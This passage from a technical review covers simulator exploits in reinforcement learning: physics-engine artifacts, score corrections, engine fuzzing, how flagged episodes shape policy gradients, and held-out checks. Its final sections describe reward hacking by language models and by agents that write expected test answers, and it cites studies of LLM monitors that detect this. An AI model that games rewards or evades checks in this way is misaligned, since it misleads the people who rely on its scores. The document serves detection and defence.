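Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree perfectly, rose from 0.40 to 0.97. The improvement depends mostly on HyVLA dropping from first place to fourth, and there are too few trials to establish that order. The best four models on the robot are within four successes of each other out of 30, and one model's count could easily vary by two or three. HyVLA succeeded in 96.7% of its 300 episodes in the repaired engine, and using that rate would put it ahead of LingBot-VLA and lower the correlation to about 0.87. The robot also performed only three tasks, and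 one of them, stacking blocks, wasn't among the five in simulation.

The smaller threshold doesn't prevent every ejection. On RoboDojo, which runs PhysX on a GPU, the engine reported a contact about 13 mm deep between a test tube and its rack, and the tube left at 2.6 m/s. In a rerun from the previous step with PhysX on the CPU, the tube and rack didn't overlap, and the tube stayed below 0.6 m/s for the next 20 steps. PhysX uses different contact code on the GPU, and Zhou and colleagues haven't found the cause of this fault. It could matter more for training than the one they repaired, because large training runs usually simulate on GPUs.

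### Four ways to correct a score

If the engine has not been repaired, someone has to decide how to count the flagged episodes. LingBot-VA's evaluation on the five tasks had $N = 260$ episodes, of which $S = 216$ were successes. An artifact appeared in $A = 59$ of the 260 episodes, and $S_A = 19$ of those 59 were successes.

| Score | Calculation | Assumption | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
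| Reported | $S/N$ | Every ejection is the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay | $(S + 21 - 10)/N$ | The policy would have kept to its recorded actions | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Exclusion | $(S - S_A)/(N - A)$ | Flagged episodes are as hard as the rest | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New episodes with the cap always on | Successes / episodes | The cap changes nothing that the task needs | 87.1% | 78.4% |

In the replay formula, 21 and 10 are the counts of LingBot-VA's changed outcomes. The corresponding counts for HyVLA were 4 and 3. If only flagged episodes can change, LingBot-VA's true success rate lies between 75.8%, if all flagged episodes fail, and 98.5%, if they all succeed. For HyVLA, the range is 86.0% to 96.0%.

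HyVLA's score with the cap always on is below its own range, so the assumption behind that score is doubtful. The cap seems to interfere with some tasks. With it on, HyVLA's success rate at placing an object in a basket fell from 95% to 45%, and LingBot-VA's fell from 90% to 50%.

Zhou and colleagues use the replay score as their best estimate because it changes the least. But new episodes in the repaired engine gave 98% for LingBot-VA and 96.7% for HyVLA, much closer to the exclusion scores than to the replay scores. Replay probably scores too low here because the short cap leaves later ejections in place. Exclusion could be less accurate on another benchmark, for example if ejections happened mostly in cluttered scenes that were hard anyway. The choice of score also changes which model leads, with HyVLA ahead on the reported and replay scores and LingBot-VA ahead on the exclusion and new-episode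 scores.

### When recorded actions no longer fit

Replay with changed physics is less reliable the earlier the change takes effect. Zhou and colleagues replayed all 260 LingBot-VA episodes in the repaired engine from the start. Of the 40 flagged failures, 34 passed, but 27 of the 197 successes without an artifact failed.

The new threshold also changes ordinary contacts during the grasp. In four can episodes that Zhou and colleagues examined, the replay diverged from the recording between steps 3,499 and 5,322, while the artifact in the 22 m/s episode occurred near step 11,000. If the can sits slightly differently in the gripper, a policy can detect the difference and adjust, but replay sends the same commands regardless. An engineer can therefore use replay to test a brief change near one event, but needs new episodes to measure the effect of a permanent repair.

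### Testing the engine before training

Replay finds a fault only after an episode has triggered it. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, can find some faults before any policy trains. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) applied fuzzing to Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble, four engines that also compute gradients, meaning how the final state would change with the initial state.

Their test relies on a property of simple mechanical systems. Under fixed external forces, only one initial state leads to a given final state, so if $f$ is the simulation, then

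$$f(s_0) = f(s_0') \quad\text{implies}\quad s_0 = s_0'.$$

PhyFu picks an initial state, shifts it slightly, and uses the engine's gradients to adjust the shift so that the original and shifted runs end in the same state. If the final states match while the initial states still clearly differ, the simulation is wrong. If the adjustment never converges, the gradients are wrong. PhyFu generates the initial states by simulating a valid scene under random forces, because over 70% of randomly chosen arm poses were visibly invalid, for example with the robot's palm under the ground.

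The property requires motion that is deterministic, non-chaotic and frictionless. Two books pushed across a table from different places at different speeds can stop at the same spot, so a correct engine would fail the test when friction is present. The test therefore can't be used for realistic grasping, which depends on friction.

In eight test scenes with 10,000 inputs each, Xiao and colleagues found 5,932 inputs that broke one of the two rules. They count 341 of these as possible false alarms, because the thresholds needed manual tuning for each scene. One bug in Nimble applied collision impulses twice when several objects collided at once. In a head-on elastic collision between a moving ball and one of equal mass at rest, a doubled impulse conserves total momentum but multiplies the kinetic energy by five, so an energy check would also catch it. Many of the other errors affected only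 gradients, which most reinforcement learning on simulators doesn't use.

Xiao and colleagues decided against running the same scene in several engines and comparing the results, although that would be simpler. Engines model materials and divide time into steps differently, so two correct engines can produce different results. Changing one setting within a single engine avoids this problem.

A designer who trains on PhysX can't use PhyFu unchanged, because its search needs gradients from the engine. It is simpler to repeat the can-and-basket stress test with the task's own objects and check whether any of them gains energy. The poses should include small gaps as well as overlaps, since PhysX's false contact arose across a gap. The shapes also matter, because bouncing balls would probably never have exposed that fault.

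## What to do with a flagged episode during training

A training loop can treat a flagged episode in six simple ways. In the table, the return is the sum of an episode's rewards.

| Treatment | What the policy update receives |
|---|---|
| Log only | The episode with its full return |
| Discard | Nothing from the episode |
| Zero | The episode with a return of 0 |
| Penalise | The episode with its return minus a fixed amount |
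| Shrink by severity | The episode with its return multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 |
| End at the violation | The steps up to the violation, with no later reward |

Discarding and zeroing look almost the same, since the exploit earns nothing either way. They can nevertheless train quite different policies.

### How discarding differs from zeroing

Let $G$ be an episode's return, $p(\tau)$ the probability that the policy produces episode $\tau$, and $F$ equal to 1 if the check flags the episode and 0 otherwise. A policy-gradient method estimates

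$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\left[(G-b)\,\nabla\log p(\tau)\right],$$

where $b$ is a baseline, usually an average return. Episodes with returns above the baseline become more likely and those below it less likely. When the update uses every episode, a constant baseline reduces noise without changing the average gradient.

Write $k$ for the share of episodes without a flag and $\mu$ for their mean return. Zeroing makes the expected return $\mathbb{E}[(1-F)G] = k\mu$, and the product rule gives

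$$\nabla(k\mu) = k\,\nabla\mu + \mu\,\nabla k.$$

The first term improves the unflagged episodes. The second makes unflagged episodes more common, as long as $\mu$ is positive.

Discarding keeps only the unflagged episodes and compares them with a baseline. Because $\mu = \mathbb{E}[(1-F)G]/k$, the quotient rule leads to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-F)(G-b)\,\nabla\log p(\tau)\right] = k\,\nabla\mu + (\mu-b)\,\nabla k.$$

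If the baseline is the mean return of the kept episodes, $b=\mu$ and the second term disappears. The policy then maximises its return given that no flag occurs, regardless of how often flags occur. With no baseline, discarding flagged episodes has the same expected gradient as zeroing their return.

A baseline above $\mu$ is the dangerous case, because the second term becomes negative and the update makes flagged episodes more common. This happens if the code averages the returns of all episodes, including the exploits, before removing the flagged ones. A critic, the network that many algorithms train to predict returns and use as a baseline, can cause the same problem if it learns from the unfiltered returns.

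### An example with three behaviours

Suppose a policy chooses between an exploit, an honest success and an honest failure with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. It sets these probabilities with a softmax, so each behaviour has an adjustable score $z_j$, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to $e^{z_j}$. Honest success earns 1 and honest failure 0. The exploit would also earn 1 if nobody intervened. If the update multiplies $\nabla\log p$ by $w_i$ for behaviour $i$, the gradient for each logit is

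$$g_j = p_j\left(w_j - \sum_i p_i w_i\right).$$

Suppose a policy produces exploits with probability 0.5, honest successes with probability 0.2 and honest failures with probability 0.3, and the check flags every exploit. Zeroing the reward of flagged episodes leaves a reward of 1 for honest success only, so the mean reward is 0.2 and the gradient on the exploit's logit is $0.5\times(0-0.2)=-0.10$. Discarding flagged episodes instead makes the mean reward of the kept episodes $0.2/0.5=0.4$. The logit gradients are then $0.2\times0.6=0.12$ for honest success, $0.3\times(-0.4)=-0.12$ for honest failure and zero for the exploit.

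| Treatment | Exploit | Honest success | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.15 | 0.06 | −0.21 |
| Zero | −0.10 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Discard, baseline from kept episodes | 0 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Discard, baseline from all episodes | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.17 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.14 |
| Penalty of 2 | −0.35 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

The values for discarding are averages over the whole batch. Averaging over only the kept episodes divides these values by the share of episodes kept, which doubles them here, to 0, 0.24 and −0.24 with the recommended baseline.

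If training continues with small steps of this kind, discarding never changes the exploit's logit, and the other two logits move by equal and opposite amounts. When honest success reaches 98.5% of kept episodes, the exploit still accounts for about 20% of all episodes. An engineer who plots success only among kept episodes would think the task almost solved. A neural network shares its parameters between behaviours, so a real exploit might become more or less common as a side effect, but nothing in the expected gradient specifically opposes it.

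The last two rows show why the size of a fixed penalty matters. At these probabilities, the exploit's logit still grows if the penalty is below 0.6. Above 1.4, the average reward is negative, and honest failure becomes more likely because it avoids the penalty. A policy might then learn to keep the peg away from the hole.

Setting a flagged episode's return to zero is a punishment only if other episodes earn more than zero. Some reward functions subtract the distance to the target at every step, so all returns are negative, and zeroing an episode that would have earned −60 raises its return by 60. Multiplying a negative return by a weight below 1 also raises it. The designer should either shift the rewards so that ordinary returns are positive or give flagged episodes a return lower than any physically plausible episode earns.

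### The IndustReal experiment

The clearest evidence on these treatments in training comes from the peg-insertion work of Tang and colleagues in 2023. Their simulation-aware policy update combines a filter and a weight. The filter leaves an episode's return out of the update if the largest penetration depth $d$ exceeds 1 mm. The weight multiplies the return by

$$w(d) = 1-\tanh(d/\epsilon_d),$$

where $\epsilon_d$ is a depth scale. The weight is 1 with no overlap and falls smoothly towards 0. They trained the insertion policy with neither part, with each part alone and with both.

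| Training treatment | Overlap up to 1 mm | Overlap above 1 mm | Success in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Full return | Full return | Below 40% |
| Filter only | Full return | Return not used | Below 40% |
| Weight only | Return × $w(d)$ | Return × $w(d)$ | Below 40% |
| Filter and weight | Return × $w(d)$ | Return not used | 84.9–87.6% |

Tang and colleagues applied the treatments during training, then measured success rates in the simulator with 5 seeds of 1,000 trials each. They counted successes under several limits on overlap, from 0.5 mm to no limit, and the ranking was the same at both extremes. If the rates are shares of all trials, only 2.7% of the combined policy's trials succeeded with more than 0.5 mm of overlap.

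Surprisingly, the baseline policy scored below 40% both with no limit on overlap and with the strict limit. If it had learned to succeed by pushing pegs into walls, it should have scored well without a limit and badly with the strict one. The experiment therefore shows that the combination helped the policy learn insertion at all, but gives less direct evidence that the combination stopped a successful exploit. The baseline may still have exploited the reward for partial alignment, which a policy can receive without getting the peg to the bottom.

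Tang and colleagues write that the update does not use the return of a deeply overlapping episode, which could mean that the filter discards the episode or sets its return to zero. The formula for the weight is clearer, since it scales the whole return, including the success bonus. A deep overlap therefore counts as a poor result, much as it would if the return were set to zero.

NVIDIA's *Transferring Industrial Robot Assembly Tasks from Simulation to Reality* gives a different reason for the weight, namely that experience should count for less when the simulation is unreliable. This reasoning would suggest multiplying the episode's whole contribution to the gradient:

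$$w\,(G-b)\,\nabla\log p \quad\text{instead of}\quad (wG-b)\,\nabla\log p.$$

As $w$ approaches zero, the first expression approaches discarding and the second approaches zeroing. A designer who copies the method should decide which one they want.

The definition of depth is also ambiguous. In the text, Tang and colleagues use the maximum depth over the sampled points, but their table of rewards describes it as a mean. The choice could change the weight substantially. If 50 of 1,000 points lie 1 mm deep and the rest are outside the wall, the maximum is 1 mm and the mean over all points is 0.05 mm. With $\epsilon_d$ at 1 mm, the weights would be 0.24 and 0.95, respectively.

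### Why only the combination worked

Tang and colleagues don't explain why each part failed alone. The filter's failure is easier to understand. With the filter alone, a peg can sink 0.9 mm into the wall, well beyond the clearance, and the episode still receives its full return. With the weight, every extra fraction of a millimetre lowers the return.

The failure of the weight alone is harder to explain, and the depth scale matters here.

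| Overlap | Share of return kept, $\epsilon_d$ = 1 mm | Share kept, $\epsilon_d$ = 5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 54% | 90% |
| 1 mm | 24% | 80% |
| 2 mm | 4% | 62% |

At a scale of 1 mm, a deep overlap already gets almost no reward, so adding a filter should change little. At 5 mm, the filter matters a great deal, but the weight barely affects the overlaps that the filter lets through. In both cases, one of the two seems to account for most of the effect, so a jump from below 40% to about 85% is hard to derive from the expected gradient alone.

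The curriculum may have amplified a small difference. All four policies trained with Tang and colleagues' two other methods, a reward based on signed distance and a curriculum that starts some pegs already inside the hole. The curriculum removes the easiest starting positions only when average success exceeds 80%, so a policy that levels off at 78% never moves on to the harder starts that a policy reaching 82% trains on.

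The low results could also be partly due to chance. Tang and colleagues describe using the five seeds to vary the tests of policies they had already trained. If they trained each treatment only once, one poor run could explain one of the low results, but probably not all three. Repeating the experiment with at least five training runs per treatment would address this. The log should include the share of episodes the filter removed and the curriculum stage, to help distinguish between the explanations.

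### Whether later work reused or retested it

Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2024), in *AutoMate*, reused the method on 100 two-part assemblies, with two changes. They measure the overlap at every time step instead of once per episode, so a brief overlap lowers the reward only for the steps in which it occurs. They also add the success bonus outside the weight:

$$G = w_{\text{SBC}}\sum_t w_{\text{overlap}}\,(\text{dense rewards}) + R_{\text{succ}},$$

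where $w_{\text{SBC}}$ depends on the difficulty of the curriculum stage. The bonus $R_{\text{succ}}$ depends on the distance between the part and its goal at any step. As written, a policy that forces a part through the wall to its goal still collects the full bonus. Anyone who reuses the formula should probably make the bonus conditional on the overlap too.

In *AutoMate*, the full method succeeded in 81.5% of simulated evaluation trials on average, compared with 38.5% for a reimplementation of the 2023 approach. Both methods include the overlap-based update in their reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. The gain comes from imitating reversed disassembly paths. The 38.5% result shows that a method that works well on pegs can do poorly on other shapes.

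Most meshes in *AutoMate*'s source dataset overlapped when fully assembled, so Tang, Akinola and colleagues moved the vertices of each plug to leave a clearance of 0.5 mm. Without such a repair, an overlap filter could reject episodes in which the robot completes the task. Before training, a designer should place the parts in their goal pose and confirm that the check doesn't flag that pose.

After that, published descriptions mostly omit the method. The publication page of Tang and colleagues at NVIDIA lists the Factory environments in Isaac Lab as the successor to their original training code. *Isaac Lab* (2025), the paper on that framework, credits the earlier work for policies that transfer to real robots, but its account of assembly doesn't mention the overlap-based update. NVIDIA's *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Industrial Robotic Assembly Applications* describes a gear-assembly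 policy trained with methods from the 2023 work. The policy's reward consists of distance to the goal and penalties for abrupt motion.

Recent insertion policies have transferred to real robots without an overlap term in the reward. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng et al., 2026) trained policies in Isaac Lab's Factory environments for clearances down to 0.02 mm. The reward combines alignment, insertion depth, action penalties and progress bonuses. A policy trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg succeeded in 95.0% of trials across eight unseen real tasks. The depth reward is multiplied by a factor that falls with horizontal misalignment, which may discourage pushing a peg down in the wrong place. At the smallest clearance, a 1 mm filter would in any case allow an overlap fifty times as large as the gap.

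Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Precise Assembly*, focus on the collision geometry. They build each hole from exact convex pieces and simulate 1,000 steps per second, compared with 120 in the 2023 experiment. In a test without friction, soft contacts still let pegs up to 0.02 mm too large slip into the hole, but this error is tiny compared with the training clearance of 1.0 to 1.5 mm per side. Their policy inserted real pegs in 173 of 237 trials using only joint sensing, and they describe no overlap filter. Better geometry and shorter time steps may remove much of the need for one.

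High success in simulation still doesn't guarantee transfer to a real robot. Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) report in *SPARR* that policies trained in the style of *AutoMate* exceeded 99% success in simulation on ten selected tasks but achieved only moderate success on the real robot. They attribute the gap to differences in dynamics and errors in estimated positions, and they correct it with a second policy trained on the real robot. None of these later works repeats the comparison of filtering and weighting, so the 2023 result still rests on one task.

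### Lost data and bias against fast motion

Early in training, a policy often collides with objects, so a strict filter may remove most of the first batches. If it flags 90% of 4,096 episodes, only about 410 remain, and the random error of the gradient estimate is roughly three times as large. If it flags every episode, discarding them leaves no data and zeroing their returns makes them all equal, so the policy has nothing to learn from in either case. A penalty that grows with penetration depth would still penalize a 5 mm overlap more than a 2 mm one.

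Bronars and colleagues avoid a similar problem by introducing a penalty late. They first train their deployed policy without safety limits and, once it has learned the task, penalise joint speeds and commanded torques above one sixth of the hardware limits. A late penalty suits limits on speed and effort, because the crude early behaviour still solves the real task, but it suits exploits less well. In the three-behaviour example, the exploit's logit grows 2.5 times as fast as that of honest success without intervention, so the policy would first learn the exploit and later have to unlearn it.

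False alarms affect zeroing and discarding differently. Suppose a fast insertion earns 1.0 and a slow one 0.9, and the check wrongly flags 30% of the fast ones. Under zeroing, a fast insertion is worth only 0.7 on average, so the policy learns to move slowly. Any false-alarm rate above 10% would reverse the preference. Under discarding, the remaining fast insertions still earn 1.0, so the policy still prefers them, although it learns from fewer examples.

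Discarding flagged episodes can favour reckless behaviour. Suppose that slamming the peg downwards inserts it cleanly in 20% of attempts and causes a flagged overlap in the other 80%, while a careful approach succeeds in 90% of attempts with no flags. Discarding the flagged attempts leaves slamming with a 100% success rate, so training favours it over the careful approach. Keeping those attempts but setting their reward to zero counts them as failures, so slamming scores 20% against the careful approach's 90%.

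The treatment should therefore depend on what caused the flag. If the policy pressed a peg into a wall and the penetration depth grew with the motion, zeroing the reward or applying a penalty is appropriate. If the reported depth grew faster than the bodies moved, the contact is probably an engine error, and discarding the episode avoids penalizing the policy for it. The can that was falsely ejected is an example of this second case. The designer should still track how often episodes are discarded for this reason, because a policy might learn to provoke false contacts that help it.

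Flagged successes also affect decisions outside the policy update. A curriculum that advances at 80% success will advance on exploits if it counts them as successes, and someone who picks the best of several training runs by success rate may pick the one that best exploits the simulator. For both purposes, a flagged success should count as a failure and stay in the denominator of the success rate. The policy update can use a different rule.

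### Ending the episode at the violation

Ending a flagged episode early saves simulation time and prevents the policy from collecting reward after the physics has failed. It also removes all future rewards, whether positive or negative. If the policy would have earned 0.1 per step for another 200 steps, it loses 20 in reward. If it would instead have received −0.1 per step, it avoids a total penalty of 20, and a policy that can't yet solve the task may learn to cause a violation as soon as possible.

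A final penalty can keep the policy from gaining by ending an episode early with a violation, if the penalty exceeds the largest total negative reward the policy could avoid that way. The code must also remove any success bonus earned in the same step, or the policy will still be rewarded for moving a peg through the wall to its goal. Finally, the code must treat the violation as a true ending. When a time limit cuts an episode short, training code often adds the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed. If it does the same after a violation, the policy loses much less by the violation.

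A faulty check can be worse than no check. Isaac Lab's *Extensions Changelog* records that the termination test for excessive joint effort was inverted until version 0.45.3, released in August 2025. The test reported a violation when the motor applied exactly the torque the controller requested, which means the motor was within its limit. A training run that used this test would have ended sound episodes and let those with overloaded motors continue. Running every new check in log-only mode first, on one episode that should pass and one that should fail, would catch such a mistake.

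### Policies that settle just under a limit

With a hard limit at 1 mm, the policy receives no penalty for an overlap of 0.99 mm. If overlap makes the task easier, training will push the depth to just below the limit. A histogram of depths across a batch can show this as a cluster of episodes slightly under 1 mm.

The smooth weight in the 2023 experiment works against this because its slope is steepest at zero. With $\epsilon_d$ at 1 mm, the first 0.1 mm of overlap reduces the return by about 10%, so the overlap is worthwhile only if it raises the return by more than that. But the weight also reduces the return for harmless overlap. An episode in which an object rests 0.4 mm deep in MuJoCo's soft contact would keep only 62% of its return.

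A reward function in ManiSkill, a library of simulated manipulation tasks, offers a compromise. The function, in *mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards*, returns 1 when a value is within chosen bounds and a number between 0 and 1 outside them. With an upper bound slightly above the resting overlap, ordinary contact carries no penalty, and the penalty grows as contact deepens. The policy can still use any overlap up to the bound without penalty, so the bound has to be well below the overlap that would make the task easier.

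A barrier penalty makes the region near the limit expensive. OmniSafe, a library for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, includes a method with the penalty

$$\kappa\,\frac{J_C}{C-J_C+\epsilon},$$

where $J_C$ is the measured cost, $C$ its limit, $\kappa$ the strength of the penalty and $\epsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the penalty is $\kappa$ at half the limit, $9\kappa$ at 90% of it and $99\kappa$ at 99%. The method uses the average cost per episode, so a few deep overlaps can hide among many clean episodes. A designer would still need a limit for single episodes.

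A simpler approach is to train with a stricter limit than the task requires. If the largest acceptable overlap is 1 mm, the training limit might be 0.6 mm, so a policy that settles just under the limit still has some margin. The stricter limit does cause more false alarms on heavy objects and firm grips.

### Keeping some checks out of the training signal

Once a check influences the reward, the flag rate may fall because the policy has stopped producing unphysical motion, or because it has learned to produce unphysical motion that the check doesn't detect. For example, training would favour an overlap that falls between the sampled points over one that the check detects.

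A second check that never affects the reward can help show whether a drop in flags means fewer implausible episodes or a policy that has learned to evade the first check. Suppose the training check measures sampled depth, and the held-out check runs a finer mesh comparison or an energy test on 1% of episodes. If the training check's flag rate falls from 10% to 1% while the held-out rate stays at 10%, the policy is probably evading the training check. If both rates fall together, the improvement is more likely to be real. The held-out check should measure something different, because a copy of the training check with another threshold would miss the same errors.

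The evaluation in the 2023 experiment lacked this independence. Tang and colleagues checked successes for overlap with the same maximum-depth measure they had used in training, so the evaluation would miss any overlap that the training check missed. Their real-robot trials were an independent check, because a real peg can't pass through a wall. The insertion policy seated the peg in 46 of 60 attempts (77%), and nearly all failures came from the peg slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole. This is good evidence that the final policy didn't depend on overlap. Tang and colleagues report no such trials for the other three treatments, so the result can't show how much the filter contributed.

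Held-out checks have practical advantages too. They can be slow, because they need only a sample of episodes, and their false alarms don't distort what the policy learns. Exact replay with a changed solver setting, for example, takes far too much compute to run on every training episode but is feasible for twenty per day.

Held-out checks can still lose their independence. If an engineer rejects every policy that fails the held-out check and adjusts the reward until one passes, the check has become part of the selection process, though with far fewer trials than the training algorithm uses. Keeping one check for the final decision, and running it as rarely as possible, limits this effect. The checks left in the training loop should cover problems where a delay would do significant harm, such as invalid states, which can corrupt a whole batch, and exploits that someone has already confirmed.

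## Reviewing high-reward episodes in games, driving simulators and language-model environments

Automatic checks find only the faults that someone thought to measure. To find others, engineers commonly sort a batch of episodes by reward, or by a sudden rise in reward, and inspect the top-ranked episodes and a random sample. This method doesn't need a physics engine, so people also use it for game-playing agents and language models.

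### The top of the ranking and the random sample

The highest-reward episodes show what training is reinforcing. An exploit that earns more than the intended behaviour will be concentrated among them long before it is common overall. Suppose 40 of 4,096 episodes contain an exploit and these earn more than nearly all the others. The 50 highest-reward episodes will include most of them, whereas a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of including none.

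A reviewer can't tell how common an exploit is from the highest-reward episodes alone. Suppose the reviewer finds exploits in 33 of the top 41 episodes, and in 1 of 50 drawn at random from the other 4,055. The best estimate is then that about 81 of those 4,055 episodes contain exploits, more than twice as many as in the top 41. That estimate is very rough, since finding one case in a sample of 50 is compatible with a total of anywhere from about 2 to 430.

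Sorting episodes by raw reward can work poorly when tasks differ in difficulty, because the easiest tasks fill the top of the list. Ranking each episode against others from the same task or starting state is usually better. Sorting by the rise in reward since an earlier version of the policy puts newly learned behaviour near the top, and reviewers can start watching an episode where its reward jumps.

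Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how an exploit spreads during training. They trained a small language model using grades from a second model, plus a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. This let them compare the training reward with the grade without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its training reward kept rising while that grade levelled off or fell.

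Wang and colleagues dated the start of the exploit to the first training step at which the smoothed gap between the two grades and the smoothed share of high-scoring answers containing the feature had both passed their limits. The start ranged from step 68 to step 478. In five of the six runs, the feature then became at least 40% more common within 100 steps, so a review every few hundred steps could miss the whole change.

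The exploit began early, at steps 68 and 116, in the two runs where the feature was at first slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones. In the runs where the feature was at first clearly less common in good answers, the exploit began after step 450. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the earliest exploits may accompany good work and be easy to overlook. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that the start of the exploit also varied substantially by chance between repeated runs, so one clean run is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

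Once the reviewer has chosen the episodes, the standard for judging them depends on the setting.

| Setting | What the reviewer compares an episode with | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | Conservation laws, solid bodies, joint limits | Material behaviour that the engine leaves out |
| Driving simulator | Recorded traffic | Unusual but legitimate driving |
| Learned simulator | A physics engine or recorded motion | States that the recordings don't cover |
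| Video game | Real physics, where the game means to follow it | Deliberate departures, such as a jump in mid-air |
| Language-model agent | The task's instructions and intended solution | Rules that nobody wrote down |

### Stalled cars in a driving simulator

A simulated car can earn a high score without breaking any physical law. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a model that generates eight seconds of traffic and lets the user increase a preference for safety, map compliance, speed or acceleration. The model learned from recorded traffic rather than by reinforcement learning, but its scores work like rewards. The speed score only penalizes movement, so slower cars score higher and a stationary car scores best.

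Lu and colleagues turned up the speed preference in an early version of the model and in the final one.

| Measure | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in speed score | 51.3 | 8.15 |
| Mean speed, relative to recorded traffic | 61% | 94.7% |
| Share of agents stalled | 75.9% | 65.1% |
| Share of agents off the road after 8 s | 34.6% | 32.5% |

The early version got its sixfold lead in the responsiveness score largely by stopping traffic, as the mean speed shows. The two versions also differed in training time and design, so the comparison doesn't show which change fixed the stalling.

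The other two measures, stalling and off-road rate, would have been much less useful alone. An agent counts as stalled if it moves less than 0.1 m in a step, or under 1 m/s, and almost as many agents stall in the final version as in the early one. Most of them would have stalled anyway, probably because many recorded vehicles are parked or waiting. Turning up the preference added only 2.1 percentage points to the stall rate. The off-road rate hardly differs between versions and is about twice the 17% in the recordings, which suggests a separate fault. A plausibility measure therefore needs a baseline from recorded traffic or from the same model without steering.

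Steering also has no natural limit at which it becomes an exploit. When Lu and colleagues made the preference five times as strong, the final version's score rose by 14.10 instead of 8.15, while mean speed fell to 89.1% of the recorded value. A peg inside a wall is an error whatever the reward, but someone has to choose how far speed can fall below that of real traffic before it counts as an exploit.

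### High returns inside a learned simulator

Sorting by reward can put the worst policies first. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, the ANYmal study described at the start, the policies that fell in every physics episode had earned returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in their learned simulators. A policy trained in the originally published simulator earned 2.07 but fell in only 10% of its physics episodes.

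Watching the best imagined episodes would probably not have exposed the problem, because almost none contained a fall. Even when the simulators were given the true motion leading up to a fall in a physics engine, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. To see the falls, the reviewer has to run the policy in a physics engine separate from the simulators.

The score used in that engine can be misleading too. The study compressed the published simulator in eight ways and trained policies in each copy. Policies from the two most damaged copies stood still and ignored every command. They never fell, and their returns in the physics engine ranked third and fourth among policies from the nine simulators. On a later score that measures how well the robot follows commands, standing still gets 0.069 and the original authors' policy gets 0.942.

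A physical check can also test the learned simulator by comparing the change in each predicted joint angle with the predicted joint speed. In the three simulators that produced walking policies, the mismatch was 3.3 to 3.5 times that in recorded data, compared with at least 7 times in the other six. But this pattern was identified only after the results were known, and a planned test on 19 simulators didn't settle whether the check works better than ordinary prediction error.

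Another test was to take a policy known to walk, run it in each of the 19 simulators, and measure how well it still followed its commands. This ranked the simulators clearly more accurately than prediction error eight steps ahead did. The result comes from a secondary analysis on one robot, but the test takes little enough compute to run before any training.

### Glitches in video games

Most measured evidence on spotting game glitches comes from clips of people playing, not from trained agents. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) is an exception, testing automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes from Atari games, MuJoCo and other environments. Countermeasures reduced exploits by up to 54.6% under controlled conditions, but false alarms and changing behaviour made them harder to use in practice.

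Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, collected PhysiXFails, a set of 1,000 game clips, half of which contain a physics failure. They sorted the failures into 17 categories. Violations of gravity, such as a car hovering over a street, account for 40% of the failures, and other violations of Newton's laws account for 28.2%. Another 13.8% are biomechanical, such as a character with no head, and 13.2% involve objects passing through each other.

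A developer with access to the engine's state could test for many of these failures with the penetration, energy and momentum checks. Failures involving gravity, Newton's laws or overlap make up 81.4% of the total. The missing head involves none of these, so finding it requires some knowledge of what people look like.

Li and colleagues gave their detectors only the video.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
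|---|---|---|---|
| DEVIL, which prompts Google's Gemini to rate naturalness | 69.2% | 72.3% | 62.2% |
| PhyGenEval, which asks models about physical common sense | 67.0% | 65.6% | 71.6% |
| S3R, a learned anomaly detector | 58.0% | 59.4% | 50.4% |
| MIST, a learned anomaly detector (best version) | 56.7% | 53.7% | 96.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. MIST flags nearly every faulty clip, but only because it also flags about 83% of the clips without faults. DEVIL flags about 24% of the clips without faults, so if only 1% of all clips were faulty, fewer than 3% of the clips it flagged would be faulty.

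Gemini did much better on a separate task, identifying which law a clip violates, when prompted to work out the relevant rules itself. It reached 89.5% accuracy, with 79% recall and no false alarms on physically plausible clips. The prompt clearly mattered, since a standard prompt for plain detection gave Gemini a recall of only 22%. DEVIL used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old, so current models may well do better.

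In Li and colleagues' survey of 32 software practitioners, about 84% relied on watching the screen at least sometimes, and 69% said that failures appear only briefly in long recordings. Most respondents had little experience, but their complaints are plausible. A jump in a trained agent's reward can narrow the search for these failures. The reviewer must still know the game's rules, because a second jump in mid-air may be a feature rather than a glitch.

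### Reading the transcripts of language-model agents

A language-model agent's episode is a transcript of the text it writes, the commands it runs and the results it reads. Reward hacking means getting a high automatic score without doing the intended task, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. Because transcripts are long, evaluators increasingly use a second language model to read them, then ask people to confirm what it flags.

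*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as detectors of reward hacking on 5,021 existing transcripts and shorter answers. The two best detectors were correct about 93% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.2% and 3.5% of clean cases, while the weakest wrongly flagged 35.3%. The best AUROC was 0.962, meaning a randomly chosen hacking case scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 96.2% of the time.

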